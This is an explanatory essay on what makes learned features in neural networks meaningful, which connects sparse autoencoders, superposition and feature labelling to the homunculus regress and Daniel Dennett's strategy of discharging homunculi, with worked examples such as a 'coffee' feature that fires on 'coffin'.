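# What makes a neural network's learned features mean something: the homunculus regress, Dennett's answer to it, and interpretability

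## Learned features, their labels, and what would make a label true

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output by putting lists of numbers through many rounds of simple arithmetic. A training procedure written by people adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down what any of the finished weights are for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out by looking for patterns of activity inside trained networks. If a pattern appears whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, they label it "Golden Gate Bridge".

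Attaching such a label makes a claim about meaning, and philosophers were arguing over such claims long before neural networks existed. Words on a page mean something to the people who read them. If patterns inside a brain or a machine also mean something, it can seem that they need a reader inside. Philosophers call this supposed reader a homunculus, Latin for "little man". But the little man would need meaningful patterns in his own head, and therefore a still smaller reader. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed ending this regress by splitting the reader into a team of simpler ones, then splitting those again, until the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them. Neural networks are a good place to test this proposal because researchers can record and change every number inside them.

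### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each token of the text (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of activations at every layer.

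A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which one can picture as a point or an arrow in a space with $d$ dimensions. This is why researchers talk about "activation space" and directions in it. A neuron corresponds to one position in the list, or one axis of the space, and its activation is the number at that position.

Some neurons stand for one thing, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only if the neuron is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour with respect to both.

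The leading explanation for why training produces neurons like that is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more things than it has dimensions. If there are more features than neurons, features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with three colours in a two-dimensional space, where a purple such as $(1, 1)$ combines red and blue.

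Features that share dimensions can interfere with one another, but a network can limit the interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions, each as an arrow in a plane. Two arrows can stand at right angles, so that neither disturbs the other, but five cannot all do so. If the five are evenly spread, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature at full strength leaks about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) into the readout of each neighbour. The other two readouts get a negative leak. The network passes its readouts through a function called ReLU, which removes the negative leaks by replacing every negative number with zero. Subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31 as well. This works as long as few features are active together, but when many are, the leaks add up and the readouts become unreliable. Superposition therefore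 suits sparse features, meaning ones that are absent most of the time. Such features are common in text, since most things one could mention are absent from most texts.

There is some direct evidence that networks add features together like this. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activation vectors for the two separate pictures was close to the vector for the combined picture. Across ten further examples, the match was statistically significant for the activations ($p < 10^{-5}$) but not for the raw pixels ($p \approx 0.88$), so the additivity came from the network.

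Barez and colleagues classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

If activations are sums of a few arrows drawn from a large stock, one would like to recover the stock. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In the form that *BehaviorBox* (2025) writes out, with the vectors set as columns, the two halves are

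$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, which has $d$ numbers, and $z$ is the list of $m$ feature values, where $m$ is usually several times larger than $d$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, one for each feature. Multiplying a row by $h$ measures how far $h$ points in that row's direction. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ has one number per feature, which works as a threshold when it is negative. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $m$ columns, one for each feature, and each column is the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector the decoder adds at the end, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction.

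Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\;\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over activation vectors from a large body of text. The term $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and its reconstruction, so it penalizes inaccuracy. The term $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of all the feature values, which penalizes features for being switched on. The positive number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how heavily that sum counts.

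Training can halve the penalty without switching off any features by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder column, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at one.

The resulting dictionaries are large. The public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion weights, have about 32,000 features for each layer, eight times as many as the layer has dimensions. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has trained an SAE with roughly 34 million features. The dictionaries are also somewhat arbitrary, because a second training run can return a different set of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating any SAE as having found "the" unique set.

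The SAE's loss has a term for accuracy and a term for sparsity, but none for meaning. Training produces a numbered list of directions, and the labels are added in a separate step. Someone collects the texts on which a feature is most active, and a person or, far more often now, another language model reads them and writes down what they seem to have in common.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about that property, though the network may never use it.

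In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal activation, for instance by erasing one direction or copying in a value from a different input, and observes what happens downstream. If the output changes as one would expect from the label, that is evidence that the network uses the pattern.

### Vehicle and content

These paragraphs have used "feature" both for parts of a network and for things in its input, and the literature does the same. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) points out that two of the field's founding papers each use the word in both senses. In a 2020 paper on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are mostly parts of the network, which weights connect and layers contain. But the same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", meaning features of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly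 use the word for things in the input that a neuron responds to, like the colour red or a dog's snout, but later use it for directions in activation space.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take up this diagnosis and attribute the slide to a failure to distinguish vehicle from content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that represents, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the lines of ink are the vehicles and the rivers and roads are the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content might be dogs, French or an angry tone.

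Even people who know about the problem define "feature" in opposite ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data, and uses separate terms for the vector that encodes it and the number that measures how strongly it is present. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines a feature as one of the numbers in a layer's output, so whether it corresponds to any concept is a further question. People who agree that features are internal still disagree about which internal things they are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates: neurons, directions, the entries of an SAE's dictionary, and the components of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task). There may be no single right answer. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that a network can have several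 kinds of vehicle at once, much as a language has both words and sentences, and that what the weights store should be distinguished from what the temporary activations carry.

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, in the sense that its activation predicts the concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. This definition is workable for an engineer, but under it, anyone who calls a direction a feature has already made a claim about its content, perhaps without noticing.

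It is least confusing to use "feature" for the internal pattern that someone takes to represent something, and to say "vehicle" or "content" when the difference matters. A label is then a description of the content, written by a person or a language model, and it can be wrong in the way a photo caption can.

Distinguishing contents from vehicles separates several research questions. One is which contents a network represents, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Another is which vehicles carry those contents, and in which layer. Williams and colleagues add a different kind of question, which is what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers call the search for an answer the search for a theory of content.

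### A coffee feature, with numbers

A small invented case shows where that question bites. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that every activation vector is a pair $h = (h_1, h_2)$. One row of the SAE's encoder is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and the matching bias is $-1.0$. The value of this feature is then

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8\,h_1 + 0.6\,h_2 - 1.0).$$

Suppose the word "coffee" produces the activation $(2.0,\ 1.5)$ and the word "tea" produces $(1.5,\ -0.5)$. For "coffee", the sum is $1.6 + 0.9 - 1.0 = 1.5$, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the feature's value is 1.5. For "tea", the sum is $1.2 - 0.3 - 1.0 = -0.1$, which is negative, so ReLU sets the feature's value to zero.

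A researcher runs the feature over a large sample of texts. It is active on "coffee" every time and inactive on everything else. She considers two labels: "coffee", the drink, and "words beginning with *cof*". The invented language has no "espresso" or "coffer", so "coffin" is the only word that fits one label but not the other, and the sample happens not to contain it.

| Word | In the sample? | Activation $h$ | Before ReLU | Feature value $z$ | About coffee? | Begins with *cof*? |
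|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | yes | (2.0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| tea | yes | (1.5, −0.5) | −0.1 | 0 | no | no |
| copy | yes | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0 | no | no |
| coffin | no | (0.5, 2.0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | yes |

The two labels predict the same thing for every text in the sample, so she can't use any statistic computed from it to choose between them. Then somebody tries "coffin", and the feature activates at 0.6.

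Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature in Llama 3.1 that is labeled "references to coffee" but is active on the token "coff" in general, including when it is part of "coffins". In practice, most people would conclude that the label is wrong.

The 0.6 shows that the feature is active on "coffin", but not whether that activity is correct. It is correct if the feature means "word beginning with *cof*" and wrong if the feature means "coffee". The second case is like that of a person who mistakes a coil of rope in a dim shed for a snake. The person's thought is about a snake even though there is only rope. Representations can be false, and a feature that could never be wrong would hardly be representing at all. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the same worry about the "Halle Berry" neurons of brain research,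 whose activity correlates closely with pictures of the actress.

The lower number doesn't settle the label either. A value of 0.6 against 1.5 could mean that the feature is responding weakly by mistake, but a spelling feature might equally well respond more to common words than to rare ones. Labelling the neurons themselves, perhaps $h_1$ as "drinks" because "tea" scores high on it and $h_2$ as "spelling" because "copy" does, only adds two more labels that raise the same question as the first.

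### Finding out and making true

The researcher with the coffee feature faces two questions. How does anyone find out what the feature means? And what makes it mean that, if it means anything?

These questions are easy to confuse because, for many things, only the question of how we find out is interesting. A botanist who counts the rings in a trunk discovers how old the tree was, and the tree would have been just as old if nobody had counted them. But a knot in a handkerchief means "buy milk" only because its owner, who later reads it, gave it that meaning.

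Interpretability has good and improving methods for testing whether a feature's label is true. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims about features by the evidence they require. The weakest claim is that an activation carries some statistical trace of the feature. A stronger claim is that researchers have recovered the feature's exact direction, and a still stronger one is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The most demanding claim is that a feature-based explanation correctly predicts what would happen in new situations, both inside the network and in its output.

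Suppose the coffee feature passed all these tests. We would then know when it is active and what effects that has. Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about what the feature means. One might think it means "coffee" and misfires on "coffin", while the other thinks it means "word starting with *cof*" and never misfires. They would make the same predictions about every text and every intervention.

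One could settle this disagreement by choosing the label that fits the feature's behaviour with the fewest errors. That may well be right, but the rule is itself a view about what fixes a feature's content, and it needs a defence. Applied strictly, it would also mean that no feature ever misrepresents anything, because whenever a feature fired on the wrong thing, one could widen the label to include that thing.

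Definitions that researchers use in practice leave the same gap. Ronge and colleagues adopt, as a working hypothesis, two conditions from Timo Freiesleben for when a part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and manipulating the part must change the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions. The invented feature is active on every mention of coffee, so it meets the activity condition for "coffee", but also for "words beginning with *cof*". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the corresponding point about the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature that is active whenever the bridge comes up could still be a general "bridge" or "famous landmark" feature, so one also has to check that it is inactive elsewhere. That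 check narrows down what the feature does but leaves open which of its activations count as errors.

The condition about manipulation separates the labels better. When Ronge and colleagues turned their real feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided the word "coffin" and wrote "casket", as one would expect if the feature had to do with spelling and not with drinks. This result is persuasive if a feature's effect on the output helps to fix its content, but theories of content disagree about whether it does.

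Assigning contents more rigorously does not solve this problem. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) offers a formal scheme for interpreting the vectors and positions in a transformer, but acknowledges that such an interpretation neither creates content nor explains why a given assignment is the correct one. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They note that labeling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice, and they ask whether researchers should expect a unique correct description at all.

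A person or a language model can label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active and guessing what it means. A careless or wrong guess doesn't change whatever content the feature has. The problem arises if the label needs an interpreter to make it true, so that the feature means "coffee" only because someone or something takes it to stand for coffee. A network runs even when no researcher is watching. On this view, either its features mean nothing while it runs, or something inside the network has to interpret them, and that interpreter would already have to know what coffee is.

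## The homunculus regress and Dennett's way of ending it

In "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology", Dennett (1981, pp. 119–124) turned the worry about inner readers into an explicit argument and then tried to answer it. The essay is in *Brainstorms*, a collection first published in 1978.

### Hume's Problem

The argument concludes that psychology is impossible. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

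1. Only a psychology that posits inner representations, such as ideas, images or maps, could explain the complexities of human behaviour.
2. Nothing is a representation all by itself. It represents something only for or to someone, so every representation needs a user or interpreter outside it.
3. This interpreter has to understand the representation, and needs beliefs and goals in order to do anything with it. The interpreter is therefore a homunculus.
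4. A psychology that explains understanding by means of a homunculus that understands either goes in a circle or never ends.
5. So psychology cannot explain understanding.

Seeing is the standard example. If we explain how a woman sees a tree by saying that her eyes give her an inner picture of it, the picture is no use to her unless something looks at it, and we then have to explain how that thing sees. The same problem arises if we say that she understands a sentence she hears by translating it into an inner message, because we then have to explain how she understands the message.

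Dennett calls this Hume's Problem after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who never stated it but tried hard to avoid it. Hume thought that the mind consisted of impressions and ideas, with no inner self to look at them. Thinking therefore had to happen without one, and Hume proposed that each idea triggers the next by association, as the smell of smoke might trigger the idea of fire. Dennett says this could not have worked. Even if association explains why one idea follows another, it doesn't explain why the sequence tends to make sense.

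The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a related regress, about rules, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On the view he attacked, a person acts intelligently by first considering the right rule and then following it. But one can consider a rule intelligently or stupidly. If considering it intelligently required considering a further rule, nobody could ever begin to act. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, argues that making the inner step mechanical doesn't rescue the view, because if a blind mechanism can apply the rule correctly, there was no need to posit an inner act of applying it. This is a fair challenge to Dennett, who ends the regress by making the inner steps mechanical and so has to show that those steps explain something.

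### The argument applied to learned features

The premises of Hume's Problem do not all carry over equally well from brains to neural networks.

Applied to neural networks, the premise that psychology needs inner representations becomes the premise that nobody can explain what a network does without positing features. This premise has less support than the original. Psychologists had to guess at what was inside a head because they could not follow the whole process, whereas researchers can follow every multiplication in a network and could in principle work out its next output by hand without mentioning a feature. Barez and colleagues define a circuit so that its nodes can be features or plain components such as layers, which lets a researcher describe a mechanism without claiming that any part of it represents something. Features offer an explanation short enough for a person to use, which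 is a good reason to posit them but doesn't settle whether they have contents.

The premise that nothing represents except to someone is no stronger for networks, though it can seem so because people or language models add the labels. That fact shows only where the labels come from. On pages 100 and 101 of *Brainstorms*, Dennett separates the content a signal has for the system it informs from the content outsiders assign to it. An outsider might read the signal from a light-sensitive cell in the eye as "red light at this location", but the cells that receive it have no use for information about red light. He suggests that they get, at best, something like "it is intensely F at this location", where F is a blank that nobody has filled in. Similarly, a later layer in the network receives the coffee feature's value, 1.5, and processes it without the label. Networks do make it easier to mistake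 a label for content.

Neural networks greatly weaken the premise that whatever interprets a representation must understand it. As long as nobody knew what used the representations in a brain, one could imagine that something intelligent read them. We know exactly what uses the features in a network: weighted sums and functions such as ReLU. None of these has beliefs or goals, yet features change the output. Either something can use representations without understanding them, or features have no users of the kind the argument requires.

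Finally, a network contains no endless series of readers, because it has a fixed number of layers and produces its output after a fixed number of steps. But the explanation is still circular, because any reader of the coffee feature would have to be able to think about coffee.

### Splitting the homunculus

Dennett accepts that theories of the mind are full of homunculi and doesn't think this is a disaster. On page 12 he compares positing a homunculus to borrowing money. A theorist who calls something in the brain a "message" or a "command" takes out a loan of intelligence, because a message is pointless unless something can read it. The loan is acceptable as long as the theorist eventually pays it back by explaining the reader away.

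Dennett found his model for ending the regress in the artificial intelligence of the 1970s, when programmers wrote out every step by hand. On page 80, he describes a programmer who starts with a whole ability, such as understanding questions in English, and splits it into smaller jobs: recognising that something is a question, telling subjects from predicates, ignoring irrelevant ways of parsing the sentence. Each job gets a box in a flow chart, and drawing the box amounts to saying "put a little man in there". The little man needs some intelligence, but less than the whole program seemed to need. The programmer then splits his job among still less clever little men, and so on, until they only have to pick the larger of two numbers or remember whether to say yes or no. A machine can do that, so the programmer replaces them with one, which Dennett calls discharging the homunculi.

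The regress started because the inner reader had to have every talent of the person it was supposed to explain. If each reader has fewer talents than the last, the series ends. In his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett mocked the idea of replacing the little man with a committee. He calls that mockery "a big mistake" in a footnote on page 81 of *Brainstorms*.

On page 83 Dennett requires that the last homunculi, the smallest parts, do nothing that takes intelligence. He ties this requirement to Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed rules without insight. If the thesis is right, a computer could run any theory that leaves no intelligence unexplained. Dennett expected neurons to be simple enough to be the last homunculi,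 though he never meant the stopping point to be a particular piece of anatomy. Conscious Entities (2013), a blog on the philosophy of mind, notes that he later thought he had underestimated neurons.

Dennett treats a working program as proof that the theory behind it contains no clever homunculus, since the program won't run if the programmer forgets to explain a step. This was a demanding test for programs that people wrote by hand, but a trained network passes it automatically. The network runs and contains only arithmetic, even though nobody needed a theory of how it understands English to build it.

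### Six times eight

The philosopher John Searle illustrates the strategy clearly in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990, pp. 28–29), where he asks how a computer multiplies six by eight. He thinks the strategy fails because, in his view, even zeros and ones exist only for an observer. The version of his example below fills in the arithmetic and uses a team of clerks as the homunculi.

The head clerk receives the order "six times eight". All he does is ask a colleague to add six to itself seven times, which will give 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 and 48. The colleague can only add numbers in binary, so he first has someone convert the six. In binary, the places from right to left are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. Six is $4 + 2$, so the converter writes 110.

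The adding clerk then hands out the columns, from right to left, to a clerk who has nothing but this table:

| 1s in the column, including any carried 1 | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 1 |
| three | 1 | 1 |

To add 110 to 110, the column clerk looks at the right-hand column, finds no 1s, and writes 0. The middle column has two 1s, so he writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column has two 1s and the carried 1, which makes three, so he writes 1 and carries 1. He writes the last carried 1 in front. The result is 1100, which is $8 + 4 = 12$. Adding 110 six more times gives 10010, 11000, 11110, 100100, 101010 and finally 110000, which is $32 + 16 = 48$.

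The column clerk doesn't know how to multiply or add, and he doesn't need to know that the marks are numbers. A few switches can replace him. We can see exactly how the team multiplies even though no member can do it alone.

The example also partly answers Tanney's challenge. If the switch for carrying sticks at 0, the middle column of 110 plus 110 still gives 0, the left-hand column now has only two 1s and also gives 0, and the machine gives 0 as the sum of six and six. Somebody who knows the steps can predict this particular mistake, which somebody who knew only that the machine multiplies would have no reason to expect. So the steps explain something even though each is mechanical.

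### Cleverer representations and simpler users

A much quicker way to multiply by eight in binary is to write three zeros at the end of the number. The clerk who turns 110 into 110000 needs almost no intelligence, but only because the converter has already put the six into binary. If he received the Roman numeral "VI" instead, he would need much more skill.

Dennett describes this trade-off on page 124. The rawer the representation, the more sophisticated its user has to be. His example of a raw representation is the pattern of stimulation across the retina at one instant. A user would have to be very sophisticated to pick out a face from that pattern. If some earlier parts have already found the edges and others have grouped them into a nose and a mouth, the user at the end has little left to do. This is how the homunculi near the end of a process can be simple even when the whole process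 is complex.

It limits versatility, since adding three zeros to the end of a binary number multiplies it by eight and does nothing else. Dennett says the messages between homunculi likewise can't be as rich as human conversation, because any homunculus that could use messages that rich would be too clever to discharge.

Learned features show the same trade-off. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) describes a finding about language models trained on a board game. A linear probe could read the state of the board from the activations, but only when the researchers encoded the answer they wanted from it in certain ways. A linear probe is about as simple a reader as there can be. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and checks whether the total is positive.

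A made-up case shows why the encoding can matter. Suppose a network stores two numbers about a piece on the board. The number $s$ is 1 if the piece belongs to the player who moves next and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. The number $t$ is 1 if black moves next and $-1$ if white does. A linear probe can easily detect whether the piece belongs to the next player, because $s$ is positive exactly when it does. But can a linear probe detect whether the piece is black?

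The piece is black when $s$ and $t$ are equal. The probe would therefore need weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $k$ such that $as + bt + k$ is positive when both numbers are 1 and also when both are $-1$:

$$a + b + k > 0, \qquad -a - b + k > 0.$$

Adding these gives $2k > 0$, so $k$ must be positive. The total would also have to be negative when $s$ and $t$ differ:

$$a - b + k < 0, \qquad -a + b + k < 0.$$

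Adding these gives $2k < 0$, so $k$ must be negative. It can't be both, so no linear probe can get the colour right every time. A slightly more complex probe that can multiply $s$ by $t$ can.

Did the network represent the colour of the piece? The activations determine the colour, but a reader has to multiply two numbers to recover it. A successful probe is therefore evidence about the activations and the probe together. The network's own behaviour depends on what its later layers can do with the two numbers, and those layers may be able to compute more or less than the probe can.

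### Representations that "understand themselves"

If the trade-off goes far enough, it can seem that the user disappears and the representation does all the work. Dennett says on pages 122 and 123 that nobody had the slightest idea how to blunt Hume's Problem until computer scientists came up with data structures, which are organised stores of information that a program can act on. He describes them as representations that "understand themselves". (In a footnote he adds that Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two founders of computing, had seen the possibility much earlier, but without the detailed models.)

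An example on page 102 makes this less mysterious. If a foreman tells a labourer to dig, the labourer has to hear the order, understand it and obey. In a computer that controls a digging machine, the command goes "straight to the shovel". The command is a pattern of voltages that sets switches to start the motor, and no part of the machine has to work out what the pattern means first.

Dennett immediately qualifies this by saying that getting the right command to the right tool takes a lot of switching. On page 124 he admits that one never quite gets a completely self-understanding representation, unless one considers all the representations in the system together. The pattern 110000 makes a calculator display 48, but it might open a valve in another machine. What the pattern does depends on the machinery around it, so at most the whole system "understands itself".

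A direction that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network's activations is likewise just a list of numbers without the weights that act on it. If somebody copied the coffee direction into an unrelated network with the same number of dimensions, we would have no reason to expect it to be related to coffee there.

Dennett answers the objection that data structures are too unlike maps, paintings and human statements to really be representations (pp. 124–125). If they aren't representations, he says, it is no longer obvious that psychology needs representations, since "pseudo-representations" may do just as well. So Hume's Problem fails, because either some representations don't need a reader who understands them or psychology can do without representations.

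This reply defends psychology well, though it's less helpful to someone labelling features. A psychologist can explain behaviour equally well with pseudo-representations, but if the coffee feature is a pseudo-representation, it has no content for the label "coffee" to describe, correctly or incorrectly.

### Attneave's homunculi and Nizami's objections

The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi before Dennett did, in a 1961 chapter called "In Defense of Homunculi". *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes its central claim, that we get a regress "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". Attneave assumed that a homunculus would consist of neurons, and he proposed taking jobs away from it. For instance, if neurons outside the homunculus find the edges in an image, the homunculus doesn't have to. There could even be a series of nested homunculi, provided each had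 an outer layer of functions that the next one lacked. Attneave thought that for any behaviour there must be at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it, so there may be as many of these small homunculi as there are kinds of behaviour.

Attneave's proposal and Dennett's both rely on homunculi that do less than the whole person. Attneave removes layers until he is left with a neuron that "decides", but he puts the word in quotation marks and doesn't explain what the neuron does instead. Dennett splits up every job, including the deciding, and says when the splitting may stop. He cites Attneave's chapter in note 11 on page 331 of *Brainstorms*, so Nizami is mistaken in finding it odd that Dennett gives Attneave no credit.

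Nizami thinks both proposals fail. He argues that a homunculus by definition has all the abilities of its host, so Attneave and Dennett have only redefined the word. This seems to me the wrong way to settle the matter. The question is whether an explanation needs a homunculus with all those abilities, and the example of the multiplying clerks shows that at least some explanations don't.

Nizami also objects that neurons cannot sit inside other neurons, as nested homunculi would have to. But the nested boxes in a flow chart represent jobs that are parts of larger jobs, so one worker need not be inside another. A sales department, for example, does part of a company's work. Nizami considers a similar case, an army's chain of command, and replies that it is not the kind of nesting that defines the original regress. He is right, and the chain of command comes to an end because of that difference.

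Nizami raises a further objection to the trade-off, reading it as placing the stupidest homunculi deepest in the brain, whereas physiologists generally believe that processing becomes more sophisticated on the way in from the eye. These claims are compatible, because the representations can become more sophisticated at each stage while the homunculi that use them have less left to do.

Nizami makes a stronger argument about the homunculi at the lowest level. He points out that saying yes or no is making a decision, which is something people do. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued in 1980 that Dennett had found no way to reduce the intentional to the non-intentional. Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief can be about coffee. On Margolis's view, one can make the parts as simple as one likes and still be describing them as handling information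 about something. Nizami also quotes McMullen, who argued in 2001 that the idea of "completely stupid knowers" contradicts itself.

Dennett later answered a similar charge by saying that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of mental abilities. Figdor argues in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* that this reply is too convenient, because it means no evidence could count against the theory. If scientists report that a group of neurons predicts or remembers something, a follower of Dennett can always answer that it isn't real prediction or memory.

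Figdor also doubts that the parts have to be less clever than the whole. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody calls that explanation circular. She also cites a model of learning by prediction from psychology, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed in 1981 and meant to apply both to whole animals and to groups of neurons. Twenty years later, other researchers used it to simulate patterns of neural activity. She argues that repeating an ability in the parts is harmless if we have some independent understanding of what the ability is. Physicists, for example, have equations that define rotation for both planets and atomic nuclei.

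This sensibly relaxes Dennett's rule by letting the parts share an ability with the whole, as long as the explanation of that ability ends somewhere. But it doesn't answer Margolis, because an equation for learning by prediction can describe how a number in a neuron changes without settling what, if anything, the number is a prediction of.

### Ability and meaning

Margolis and Dennett could agree about what every switch does. They disagree because the homunculus leads to two regresses, which are easy to confuse.

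The regress of ability arises when we explain how a person does something intelligent by saying that a part of her does something equally intelligent, because we then have to explain how the part does it. The regress of meaning arises when we say that an inner pattern means "coffee" because someone interprets it that way. The interpreter's own thought of coffee is another pattern with a meaning, so we have to explain what gives that pattern its meaning too.

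Dennett's strategy ends the regress of ability wherever somebody can carry it out, as we have just seen with multiplication. When he wrote, nobody had yet shown that it would also work for ordinary conversation. Language models now converse fluently using simple arithmetic, so we know that a system can have that ability without any intelligent parts, even if we can't yet describe all the steps from the arithmetic to the conversation.

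The regress of meaning is a separate problem. Suppose a theatre manager uses the multiplying machine to count the seats in six rows of eight, and a baker uses it to count the rolls on six trays of eight. The machine goes through the same steps for both. We can explain every step, down to the last switch, without learning whether the answer is about seats or rolls, because the manager and the baker supply that meaning.

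The coffee feature is a harder case, because it has no manager or baker. With a suitable way of writing fractions, the clerks could also do the sum that makes the feature active on "coffin", but we would still not know whether that activity is a mistake. In the summary of his argument, Searle similarly complains that arguments that split homunculi into simpler ones "are addressed to a different question".

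This is easy to miss because Dennett's programmer works from the top down. She starts with a job that she describes in meaningful terms, such as multiplying six by eight, and each smaller job gets its description from the one above. The adding clerk is adding sixes because somebody asked the head clerk to multiply six by eight. Her method shows how a mechanism can carry out a job that already has a meaning. A researcher studying a trained network has to start from the arithmetic and try to work out what the job was.

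Some researchers have tried to end the regress without Dennett's method. *Intelligent encoding and economical communication in the visual stream* considers networks that rebuild their input from an internal representation. Following an idea it credits to Lőrincz (1997), it proposes that the input makes sense if the network can rebuild it from components learned from similar inputs, so nobody has to make sense of the representation.

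A sparse autoencoder is a network of this kind, with activations as its input. Its errors can be measured without a reader, by comparing the copy with the original, but this comparison is the wrong test for the mistakes that matter here. A man who mistakes a rope for a snake may have an excellent inner copy of the light that reached his eyes. Likewise, an autoencoder could perfectly rebuild the activation for "coffin" using a feature we have labelled "coffee", and the match would not show whether the label was right.

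### The case that the reply ends both

A defender of Dennett can still argue that ending one regress would end the other. People presumably thought that a representation needs an interpreter who understands it because maps and sentences have no effect until someone uses them. A hiker uses a map by finding the river on it, checking that the real river is on her left, and turning right at the bridge. If we could split all of this into steps that need no understanding, the map would still have a user, but she would not need a second map in her head to read the first, so the series of interpreters would stop.

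Dennett says something close to this on page 102. Homunculi are only parts of the switching machinery, but they fix the "topic" and "vocabulary" of the messages that pass between them. How the homunculi use a message would then help determine what it is about. One could go further and say that understanding what coffee is consists of many abilities, such as recognising it, asking for it and telling it from tea. Explaining all of these abilities would then explain the understanding too, and there would be no separate regress of meaning.

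This case succeeds against the claim that meaning always requires a mind that interprets, which was a generalisation from maps, sentences and other things that people make for one another to read. A command sent directly to the shovel is at least a plausible exception, and an opponent can't rule it out just by repeating that representations need readers. The defender does have to assume that the switches at the bottom operate without anyone interpreting them, which Searle denies.

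Ending the series of interpreters doesn't settle what the last message means. Suppose later layers respond to the coffee feature by making "cup" more likely after a mention of breakfast and "lid" more likely after a mention of a funeral. They may be using the feature as a sign of the letters *cof* and getting the rest from context, or as a sign of coffee, having learned to correct for its misfires on "coffin".

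Choosing between these descriptions requires a view about which uses are proper. Dennett hints at one on page 80, where he says that events in a system have content because they normally play a certain role in a "well-designed" organisation. His fuller account, which makes meaning a matter of the best available interpretation, builds on this idea. The hint is enough to explain errors in the multiplying machine. When the carry switch sticks and six plus six comes to nothing, the machine has made an error because its builders wanted a sum. Nobody built the coffee feature to do anything in particular, so anyone who says that it misfires on "coffin" needs some other standard for what counts as an error.

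## Whether the lowest level needs a reader of its own

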